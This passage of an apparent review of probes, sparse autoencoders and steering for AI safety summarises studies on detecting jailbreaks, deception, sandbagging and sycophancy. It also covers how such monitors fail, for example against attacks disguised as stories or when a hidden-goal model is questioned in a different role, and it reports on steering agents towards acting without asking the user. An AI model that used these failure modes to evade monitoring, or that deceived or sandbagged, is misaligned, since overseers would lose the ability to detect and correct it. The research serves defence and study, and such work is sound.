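| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

The SAE probes did worse on every model, and Rahman reports that wider SAEs, other layers and nonlinear classifiers didn't change this. But the size of the gap is less certain. Fomin's test of malicious-prompt detectors also used Llama-3.1-8B and found a gap of only 0.074. The AUROC of 0.477 is also odd for a trained classifier, because it is slightly below the 0.5 expected from features with no relevant information. The probe may have learned cues that were associated with the opposite label in the test data. The much smaller gap on the 70B model could mean that the problem shrinks with scale, but the four models come from different families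 and use different SAEs.

Rahman blames the reconstruction objective, which favors directions with high variance and can drop weaker ones that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Rahman's evidence is that, within a small set of safety-related directions, one direction accounts for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% of the variance in the reconstruction error. This fits the DeepMind team's finding that SAEs lose relevant information.

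The information an SAE drops can't fully explain the shortfall, however. When Rahman gave a classifier both the SAE features and the raw activations, it reached between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance, depending on the model. This classifier had everything the SAE had dropped, so any remaining shortfall must have another cause, such as overfitting to the thousands of extra inputs.

Rahman suggests using a raw-activation probe to flag prompts and then an SAE to explain each flag. The probe scored 0.957 on jailbreak datasets left out of training, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active SAE features. Showing that these explanations are informative would also require knowing how often harmless prompts have such a concept in their top ten.

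If the training objective is to blame, one remedy is to change it. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, fine-tune an existing SAE with the loss

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0 + \beta\,\mathrm{BCE}(\sigma(w \cdot f + b),\, y)$$

where $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The last term is the error of a probe on those features, measured against the label $y$. It rewards the SAE for keeping whatever the probe needs, even if that contributes little to reconstruction. The cost is that the SAE now needs labels for each concept, and training without labels was its main advantage over a probe.

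Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), they report that SAE features reached an F1 above 0.8 on safety-related classification tasks and beat both hidden states and a bag-of-words classifier. They tried several SAE widths and pooling methods, and the choice of pooling method alone has reversed such comparisons before.

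### Long inputs and probes in production

Dense probes have since moved into commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial system far larger than the open models in most SAE comparisons. They trained the probes almost entirely on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The long test prompts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

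The table gives error rates in percent. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, given written instructions to classify the request.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly written disguises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
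| Attention over all tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Averaging token scores fails on long inputs because harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. If a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 10 points higher than the rest, it raises the average of a 200-token prompt by 5 points, but that of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001. Attention over all tokens has a milder version of this problem, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens together receive most of the weight even if each gets very little.

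Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The linear probe with a moving average has this problem, and it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. To limit both dilution and false alarms, Kramár and colleagues selected a version that takes the highest average over ten-token windows, the windowed pooling described earlier.

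The first two rows use the same linear direction and differ only in how they combine token scores. The probe that missed most of the long attacks and known jailbreaks therefore had the information needed to catch them. The method of combining scores may also explain why Smith and colleagues' linear probe held up so well against new jailbreaks, since it used the maximum score or the score of a single well-chosen token.

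The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. (The weighting treats a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.) Combining the two worked better than using either alone. In the combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to the language model. The cost saving is certain, but the error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

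The last column shows that the selected probe still missed 42.5% of attacks in a new disguise, which another Gemini model created by rewriting each attack as part of a story. The researchers don't claim that the system is robust against attackers who adapt to it.

Ordinary users can also accidentally make a probe fail. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply changes the activation at the mistyped token, which can break a probe that reads only that position. The effect fades within a few tokens, so reading the activation slightly later avoids most of the problem.

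Even a very high AUROC may not justify acting on a probe's alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 didn't necessarily identify the malicious content. In another case, acting on the output of a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an AI agent less successful at its task.

### Deception in situations the probe hasn't seen

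Harmful intent is at least partly visible in the words of a request, but a model's lie may read exactly like an honest answer, so a probe has to detect it from the activations. A probe trained on one kind of lie often fails to detect other kinds.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-play scenarios that involved deception. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm a lie about insider trading, 0.706 when it had to report on its trades, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test. Probes trained on each of these situations reached at least 0.869, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the deception, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

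They then looked for directions that would carry over. They broke the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. A language model judged from examples which of the first 100 components captured a general contrast between honesty and deception. Limiting the probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

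This is close to what Smith and colleagues at DeepMind hoped to get from SAEs, since a few interpretable directions generalised better than the whole activation. They chose their features by how well they separated the training data, a method that can't distinguish true signal from spurious correlations. Choosing features by meaning might have helped. But Yoo and Skapars tested only one small model, and their dense probe could have been improved.

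A probe trained to detect lies can learn to detect something more mundane instead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on three models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to flag the characters' false statements, especially when the true and false answers followed the same role-play instructions.

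The researchers then built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, a model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer is in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect obedience instead of truth will label the wrong answer true and the correct one false. In two similar tests, truth conflicts with how likely an answer is or with what a character believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, so the weakness lay in the training data and could be fixed while still using a linear probe.

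*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used another control, inserting responses that made no claim and so could be neither true nor false. Probes still distinguished cases where the model had instructions to deceive from cases where it didn't. A high AUROC in such an experiment can therefore come from detecting the instruction.

More varied training data may solve much of this. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes for Gemma 3 were fragile after standard training, but reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on unfamiliar writing styles once the training data covered several styles. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, are more doubtful that one detector can work for every type of deception. Their best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved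 on it by 0.108, though the second figure is an upper bound because they chose the matches after seeing the results.

The largest attempt at a general detector so far is more encouraging. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. They tested the probes on large open models, such as Qwen3.5-397B, that worked as agents on programming tasks, some with a secret second task that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

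The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The strongest language-model monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, another large model. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set. Linear probes were competitive on most of the large models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89, while probes that combined several tokens and layers scored 0.98.

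Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. When the model talked to a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the model talked to a free user, and so had no reason to promote the company, the probe caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that in this role the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal, so its denial wouldn't register as a lie. An auditor who questions a model in the wrong role could therefore find no sign of deception, even with a probe that detects it in another role. The researchers also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

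## Detecting and steering the same safety behaviour

A developer who can detect deception with a linear probe will often want to reduce it too, and could try steering the model with the direction the probe has learned. On AxBench, linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly. Other studies have tested both detection and steering on behaviours more relevant to safety, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and an agent's willingness to act without asking.

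In these results, some directions with near-perfect detection scores barely changed what the model did when used for steering, so a high detection score is little reason to choose a steering direction. Steering vectors also changed behaviours they weren't meant to change, and on some inputs they shifted the model's behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### Turning a detector into an editor

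Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, argued that if a method has correctly identified a concept inside a model, editing that concept should change the output accordingly. To compare methods on this, they described each one as an encoder, which turns an activation into scores for concepts, and a decoder, which turns the scores back into an activation:

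$$z = \sigma(hD), \qquad \hat h = zD^{-1}$$

$D$ holds the concept directions, $\sigma$ is an optional nonlinear step such as ReLU, and $D^{-1}$ is an exact or approximate inverse. To steer, the researchers change one entry of $z$ and decode the result.

| Method | What the scores stand for | How the edit gets back into the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Learned features, which someone has to label | The SAE's decoder |
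| Logit lens | Tokens in the vocabulary | Approximate inverse of the model's final step |
| Tuned lens | Tokens, after a learned correction for the layer | Approximate inverse of the correction and the final step |
| Linear probe | One labelled concept | Adding the probe's direction |

The two lenses had been tools for reading activations, so Bhalla and colleagues had to build decoders to turn edited scores back into activations. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "snow", with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. The activation $(2,1)$ gives them scores of 2, 1 and −2. To steer towards coffee, the method sets the score for "coffee" to a multiple of the highest score, say $2 \times 2 = 4$. The activation $(2,4)$ produces the edited scores of 2, 4 and −2, so the model continues from that activation. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions,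 so usually no activation fits the edited scores exactly and the decoder approximates.

The main test used 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. An edit succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

On four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the logit lens and tuned lens generally had the highest success rates for an edit of a given size. The exception was ReFT-r1, which the researchers could test only on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs, probes and difference-in-means vectors needed much larger edits. When the text stayed within one point of the unedited model's coherence, the lenses succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time. Asking the model to mention the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits.

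Every linear probe classified its training and test sentences with 100% accuracy, so detection accuracy couldn't be used to predict which probes would steer well. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes learned cues that were merely correlated with the topic in the 200 training pairs.

The test suits the lenses because it counts a word in the output, and a lens edit directly raises that word's score. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a similar pattern with difference-in-means vectors. They worked when a concept was aligned with the model's output, but steering had no effect until late layers for some concepts that were present but not aligned.

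SAEs had two disadvantages. Some features had misleading labels. For example, a feature labelled "coffee" sometimes responded to beans. The edits also left out the reconstruction error, which Templeton and colleagues had added back.

The lenses' lead didn't extend to three broader concepts: religious language, gendered language and writing in French. No editing method was consistently best for these, and prompting generally beat them all. The researchers couldn't use the logit lens for French because no short list of tokens represents a whole language.

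### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy in one model

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran a more direct test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed directions for three behaviours and used these directions both to detect the behaviours and to steer them.

| Behaviour | Training examples | Out-of-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|
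| Deception | The start of a true fact, after a system prompt that calls the assistant honest or deceptive | AI Liar: identical answers that are honest or deceptive depending on the background. Roleplaying: honest and deceptive answers to the same question |
| High-stakes awareness | Invented requests in situations with low or high stakes | Real conversations between people and assistants |
| Sycophancy | Replies to a professor who states a belief about cities, translations, companies or general facts | The same format, with claims about arithmetic |

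The sycophancy data include examples in which the professor is right. Agreeing with the professor is honest in these cases, so a probe that only detects agreement will misclassify them.

The researchers computed five directions: two by difference in means, with last-token or mean pooling, and three by logistic regression, with last-token, mean or attention pooling. They steered with the three that didn't use last-token pooling.

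They measured steering in two ways. The first asks whether steering changes the model's *judgment* of a text. The model reads a transcript without the behaviour, such as an honest answer, and then a question about whether the assistant was being deceptive. Let $D$ be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}}$$

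where "with" and "without" refer to unsteered transcripts that do or don't contain the behaviour. If $D$ averages −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones, and steering raises the honest ones to −0.2, the NIE is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Steering has moved the model's judgment halfway from honest to deceptive.

For the second measure, the model writes its own reply while steered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply shows the behaviour.

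The table gives the best detector on each out-of-distribution test and the direction that steered the model's judgment best. A steering strength of 1 shifts activations by the distance between their averages with and without the behaviour.

| Test | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering direction | NIE at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: AI Liar | Difference in means, averaged | 0.992 | Difference in means | 0.046 |
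| Deception: Roleplaying | Logistic regression, averaged | 0.706 | Difference in means | 0.349 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, averaged | 0.774 | Difference in means | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means, last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression with attention | 0.77 |

A high detection score didn't predict a large steering effect. The averaged difference-in-means direction detected deception almost perfectly on AI Liar but hardly changed the model's judgment there when used for steering. It detected high stakes with an AUROC of only 0.737, yet steering with it changed the model's judgment by more than the gap between the two kinds of conversation.

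Bajwa and Poesio expected logistic regression to detect best and difference in means to steer best. This held for high stakes and, with the two test sets combined, for deception. It reversed for sycophancy, possibly because of how they pooled tokens. The sycophantic and honest replies share a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. The last-token direction that detected sycophancy best might also have steered well, but they didn't try steering with it.

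The best layers for detection and steering also differed. The researchers detected high stakes at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steered at layers 6 to 10. They chose the layers for both tasks using difference in means, which may have given that method a small advantage over logistic regression.

### Changing a judgment without changing behaviour

Steering changed the replies much less than the judgments. On the real conversations used to test high-stakes awareness, the strongest difference-in-means steering raised the behaviour rating only from 1.67 to 2.38, despite its NIE of 1.34. On examples like the training data, the same kind of vector raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54.

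Steering changed deception ratings by at most 1.4 points on either out-of-distribution test. On Roleplaying, the unsteered replies already averaged 6.7, which left less room to make the model more deceptive. That average was probably high because the scenarios give the model a reason to lie.

The one large change in sycophantic behaviour came from difference in means at strength 1, which raised the sycophancy rating on arithmetic claims from about 1 to 9.42. The judgment measure moved in the opposite direction. Its NIE was −0.92, so the model became *less* likely to call an honest transcript sycophantic. Coherence also fell to 4.17 out of 10, so the high rating doesn't mean that the model gave clear, flattering answers.

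The steered replies matter more than the NIE for correction, because a developer wants to change what the model does. But they are weak evidence, because each rating averages only 24 replies and the researchers didn't check the LLM judge against human ratings.

The study also tested only whether steering could induce a behaviour. It applied even negative steering strengths to examples that didn't already show the behaviour. A safety team would usually want to suppress deception or sycophancy that is already present, and the best direction for that could be different. Bajwa and Poesio left SAEs for future work, so their results don't show whether an SAE feature would be better at both detecting and steering a behaviour.

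### Screening an agent's next action

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes SAE features in a wider comparison. Its safety test uses snapshots of agents working on the command line. Each snapshot contains the task, the agent's earlier actions and their results, and the next action the agent proposes. The model must label the proposed action safe or unsafe before it runs.

The snapshots let the researchers test every method on the same actions. If they had steered the agent while it worked, each method would have led it into different situations. Human experts labelled each action separately from its task, because an agent can take a harmless step in a harmful task or delete files in a harmless one.

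To find a steering direction, Cai and colleagues compared the model's activations when the same snapshot was followed by a correct label and by a wrong one. In the table, PCA uses the first principal component of all these activations, and LAT uses the first principal component of the differences within each pair. ITI shifts the outputs of 48 attention heads, chosen because probes on those heads detected the correct label well. They tested an SAE only on Gemma and steered with one feature.

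The table shows accuracy in percent on the 946 evaluation snapshots. The last two rows follow from the number of safe and unsafe actions in each model's set.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.2 | 34.7 | 33.8 |
| Prompting | 46.9 | 51.0 | 48.9 |
| Difference in means | 41.3 | 43.6 | 38.3 |
| PCA | 47.6 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| LAT | 48.3 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
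| Linear probe | 37.2 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ITI | 37.2 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| SAE feature | – | – | 33.8 |
| *Always answering "unsafe"* | 35.1 | 25.0 | 14.3 |
| *Always answering "safe"* | 64.9 | 75.0 | 85.7 |

LAT was the best steering method on Qwen and Gemma and tied with PCA on Llama. Neither the probe direction nor the SAE feature improved on the unsteered model by more than 0.2 points. But all of these accuracies are poor. Always answering "safe" would be more accurate than any of the methods, including prompting, even though it would miss every unsafe action.

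The models were labelling far too many actions unsafe. In harmful tasks, Qwen and Gemma labelled every action unsafe with every method. LAT therefore improved their accuracy only in harmless tasks, where they labelled more actions safe. Prompting, difference in means, PCA and LAT also improved Llama's accuracy in harmless tasks, but with each of these methods Llama missed all four unsafe actions there, which the unsteered model had labelled correctly. Steering seems to have made the models more likely to label actions in harmless tasks safe, without making them better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

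LAT's lead over prompting is also small, at four snapshots on Qwen and three on Gemma. Cai and colleagues ran the steering methods at several layers and strengths and reported the results on the evaluation snapshots. If they picked each method's best setting from those results, those scores are somewhat too high, and LAT's lead could easily disappear on new data.

The steering strengths aren't comparable either. The difference-in-means vector keeps its original length, the PCA, LAT and probe directions are rescaled by how far the activations spread along them, and ITI uses a different scale. The same strength can therefore make a large change with one method and a small one with another. The probe and the SAE feature may have failed because their directions were wrong or because the changes were too small.

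Results were less uniform on the benchmark's other tasks. On Gemma, the SAE feature was the best steering method for deciding whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline, with 46.3% of first decisions correct. The unsteered model scored 38.7% and prompting 65.7%. But for making answers follow a format, such as using only lowercase letters, the SAE averaged 19.2% and difference in means 33.4%. Probe directions did about as well as difference in means on these formats, so their failure on the safety test doesn't extend to every task.

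The clearest evidence that detection doesn't guarantee control comes from one of the formats, where the aim was to make Qwen end every answer with a fixed sentence. Probes on 650 of its 1,152 attention heads detected with perfect accuracy whether a prompt contained that instruction, but shifting 48 selected heads produced the sentence in 0% of answers. The detection scores didn't help in choosing which heads to change, because there were only 40 validation examples and hundreds of heads tied for first place.

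### Five traits with one main effect

Even when steering works, it may change more than the developer intended. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested this on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yap aimed to steer five traits of an AI agent separately: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference.

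Yap combined all three techniques. For each trait, a linear probe learned to distinguish prompts that call for a lot of the trait from prompts that call for little, using SAE features as its inputs. The probe's weights then determined how much of each feature's decoder direction went into the steering vector:

$$v = \sum_i w_i\,d_i$$

A probe with weights of 2 on one feature and −1 on another would give the vector $2d_1 - d_2$. A vector built this way can combine many features, including those that aren't active on the current token.

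The agent worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. The autonomy vector had the clearest effect. At strength 2, it reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and increased other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

The next table shows how each vector changed four measures at that strength. The numbers are Cohen's $d$, the change in the average divided by the typical spread between scenarios, so 1 is a large change. "Riskier calls" are those that run code or write files.

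| Vector trained for | Not asking the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of riskier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user. The persistence vector reduced the number of turns, the measure of persistence, and the deference vector made the agent defer less. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly act on one "agency axis", which runs from asking to acting independently.

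To measure specificity, Yap divides a vector's effect on its intended measure by its largest effect on any other measure. A specific vector would score well above 1. None of the five vectors scores above 1, and the persistence vector scores only $0.52/1.29 = 0.40$, even ignoring the wrong sign of its intended effect.

But the measures exaggerate the overlap. Yap counts deference as asking the user at least once and autonomy as never asking, so the two effects are always equal and opposite. Neither of those vectors could have scored above 1. An agent that stops using tools altogether also counts as autonomous, because it never asks. Yap found that the persistence and risk-taking vectors suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. Their values of 1.29 are therefore better evidence that the agent became less active than that it became more independent.

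The vectors that did increase other actions each had a distinct effect on tool use. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. With the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88% of tool calls were web searches.

The probes' scores did not predict which vectors would fail. The tool-use and risk-taking probes used the same SAE at the same layer and explained almost the same share of the variation in their labels, 79.2% and 79.5%. The tool-use vector increased useful actions, but the risk-taking vector did not at any strength. Both vectors reduced questions to the user, even though they were almost perpendicular.

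The autonomy vector worked when Yap added it to the prompt alone or to both the prompt and the answer, but it had no detectable effect when added only while the model was writing its answer. This suggests that whether this model asks or acts is largely determined before it starts to answer.

These results come from one model and 50 scenarios per setting. Yap didn't compare the vectors with difference-in-means vectors, so the study doesn't show whether the SAE helped. Still, a developer who steers an agent to be more persistent and measures only persistence could miss that it has stopped asking for permission.

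### When a vector works on some inputs and backfires on others

An average effect can also hide variation between individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using difference-in-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, many about a model's personality or attitudes. They tested two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B.

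For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one, then plotted this difference against steering strength. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. If three questions have slopes of 3, 2 and −1, the average is 1.33 and the steering vector appears to work, although it pushes the model the wrong way on the third question. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

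Part of the variation came from whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B, which is unrelated to the behaviour. Steering worked better for A in some datasets and for B in others. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the two letters in the training data, so balancing alone doesn't remove this problem. Vectors that worked on ordinary prompts usually still worked when the system or user prompt changed, but less well on average.

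Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 such datasets with the same Llama model. Steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none clearly fixed this.

Two properties of the training activations did predict which behaviours were easier to steer. One was whether the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way as the average difference. The other was how well the steering direction separated positive from negative examples:

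$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{s}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two groups' average positions along the direction, and $s$ is the typical spread within a group.

This need not conflict with the finding that detection doesn't predict steering, because $d'$ measures separation along the steering direction itself, while a probe may use a different direction. $d'$ also keeps rising with separation after detection scores have reached their ceiling. For normally distributed groups with equal spread, a $d'$ of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998 and a $d'$ of 8 gives practically 1, though the second pair of groups is twice as far apart. A developer could therefore use $d'$ as a quick first check on a difference-in-means vector, but the evidence comes from multiple-choice answers by one old model.

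Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that the unreliable behaviours don't correspond to a single linear direction. If so, no steering strength would make one vector work on every input. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always moved the answer scores in the intended direction, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

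## Comparing sparse and dense steering at equal strength

SAE features could allow more precise steering than dense vectors. A dense vector computed from refusals may also carry the tone and format of the example texts, while an SAE lets a developer keep the relevant features and drop the rest. Steering with the selected features should then change safety behaviour with fewer side effects, such as lost capability or refusals of harmless requests.

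The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and much of it depends on which dense vector the SAE is compared with. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that SAE features looked better than a dense vector spread over all of a model's layers but worse than one applied at the SAE's own layer. Three other 2026 papers propose SAE steering methods for safety, but only one includes a dense vector among its baselines.

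### A jailbreak defence built from SAE features

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called CC-Delta. It uses pairs of prompts in which a harmful request appears once on its own and once inside a jailbreak. For each SAE feature, CC-Delta averages the activation over the words of the request in each version and takes the difference. The words are identical, so any difference comes from the jailbreak around them. A statistical test then discards features whose differences could be due to chance.

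While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts the selected features back towards their values on the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse. Assogba and colleagues point out that this edit amounts to adding one fixed vector:

$$h' = h + v, \qquad v = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected features, $\Delta_i$ is feature $i$'s average activation on plain requests minus its average activation inside jailbreaks, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $\Delta_1 = 2$ and $\Delta_2 = 1$ in the toy SAE from the first section, using both features at strength 1 gives the vector $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.6, 0.8, -0.6)$. If only feature 1 passes the test, the vector is $(1.6, 0, -1.2)$.

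If $v$ included every feature, it would be the difference in means between the SAE's reconstructions, which is close to an ordinary dense vector. The SAE's role is therefore to select which parts of that difference to keep. The model can run without the SAE, which makes the steering step 13 to 29 times faster.

The researchers trained CC-Delta on five kinds of jailbreak and tested it on twelve. Their dense baseline was a difference-in-means vector at the same layer. They also tried a prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly, and latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs its activations.

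In the table, the first number is safety, which is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. The number in brackets is utility, the average of three scores: MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), IFEval (a test of following instructions) and fluency. For the two steering methods, the table shows the safest setting that lowered none of the three scores by more than 10 points.

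| Model | No defence | Reminder | Dense vector | CC-Delta | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 (74.2) | 60.1 (74.8) | 60.4 (70.5) | 63.3 (70.7) | 91.3 (65.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 (84.4) | 63.8 (84.2) | 70.1 (80.7) | 70.5 (80.5) | 99.3 (60.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 (84.2) | 77.3 (84.2) | 67.4 (84.2) | 74.1 (80.3) | 99.8 (35.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 (84.7) | 64.1 (85.1) | 57.3 (80.8) | 70.4 (79.5) | 79.5 (83.1) |

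CC-Delta was safer than the dense vector on all four models, but on Gemma-2-9B the margin was only 0.4 points. On Llama, the reminder was safer than CC-Delta and did not make the model less useful. On Qwen, adversarial training was safer than CC-Delta and reduced usefulness less, though it used about twice as much training data.

The dense vector's result on Llama looks suspicious because the chosen setting changed neither safety nor utility. The next higher strength must have exceeded the 10-point limit, so a finer search might have found a useful setting in between. With CC-Delta, the developer can adjust both the strength and the number of features, which gives more chances of finding a setting just inside the limit.

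The gap was wider against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. With a limit of 25 points on each utility score, CC-Delta scored 34 to 68 on safety, depending on the model, and the dense vector scored 18 to 48. Without a defence, the models scored 17 to 22.

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs. OpenAI's moderation service gave safety scores of 79 to 84 on the main attacks and 36 to 39 against PAIR. At the 10-point limit, CC-Delta scored lower than the filter on every model in both tests. It can score higher than the filter, but only with a larger loss of utility. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the utility scores don't count harmless requests that the filter blocks.

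Assogba and colleagues tested over-refusal with about 16,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. CC-Delta matched or beat the dense vector in most settings. With CC-Delta, the model's compliance with these requests fell more slowly than its ability to follow instructions.

They also tested which parts of the method matter, using Llama. Dropping either the matched words or the statistical test made the trade-off worse, and dropping both produced a safe model that was almost useless. The method usually needed tens to hundreds of features, and the researchers suggest that earlier attempts failed because they used only a handful. However, the features were hard to interpret. The top ones on Llama included features described as being about music artists and health-conscious drinks.

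### REINS: refusing disguised requests

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: making a refusal more likely may not be enough if the model is still strongly inclined to give the harmful answer. The method therefore switches off SAE features that support the harmful answer the model has begun to write. In the same feature space, it also strengthens features that are active when the model refuses, but only for the first few tokens.

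The researchers tested REINS on GUISE, their own set of 900 harmful requests in plausible disguises, such as a money-laundering question from someone running a film's crowdfunding campaign. Each request is paired with a harmless one on the same subject. They calibrated the methods on two thirds of the set and tested them on the rest.

The table shows results in percent for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model without chat training. Refusal-SAE, SAE-SSV and CorrSteer are earlier SAE steering methods, which Ding and colleagues adapted to this task. "Collapsed" answers are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column shows how many answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions changed.

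| Method | Harmful | Refused | Collapsed | MMLU-Pro | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
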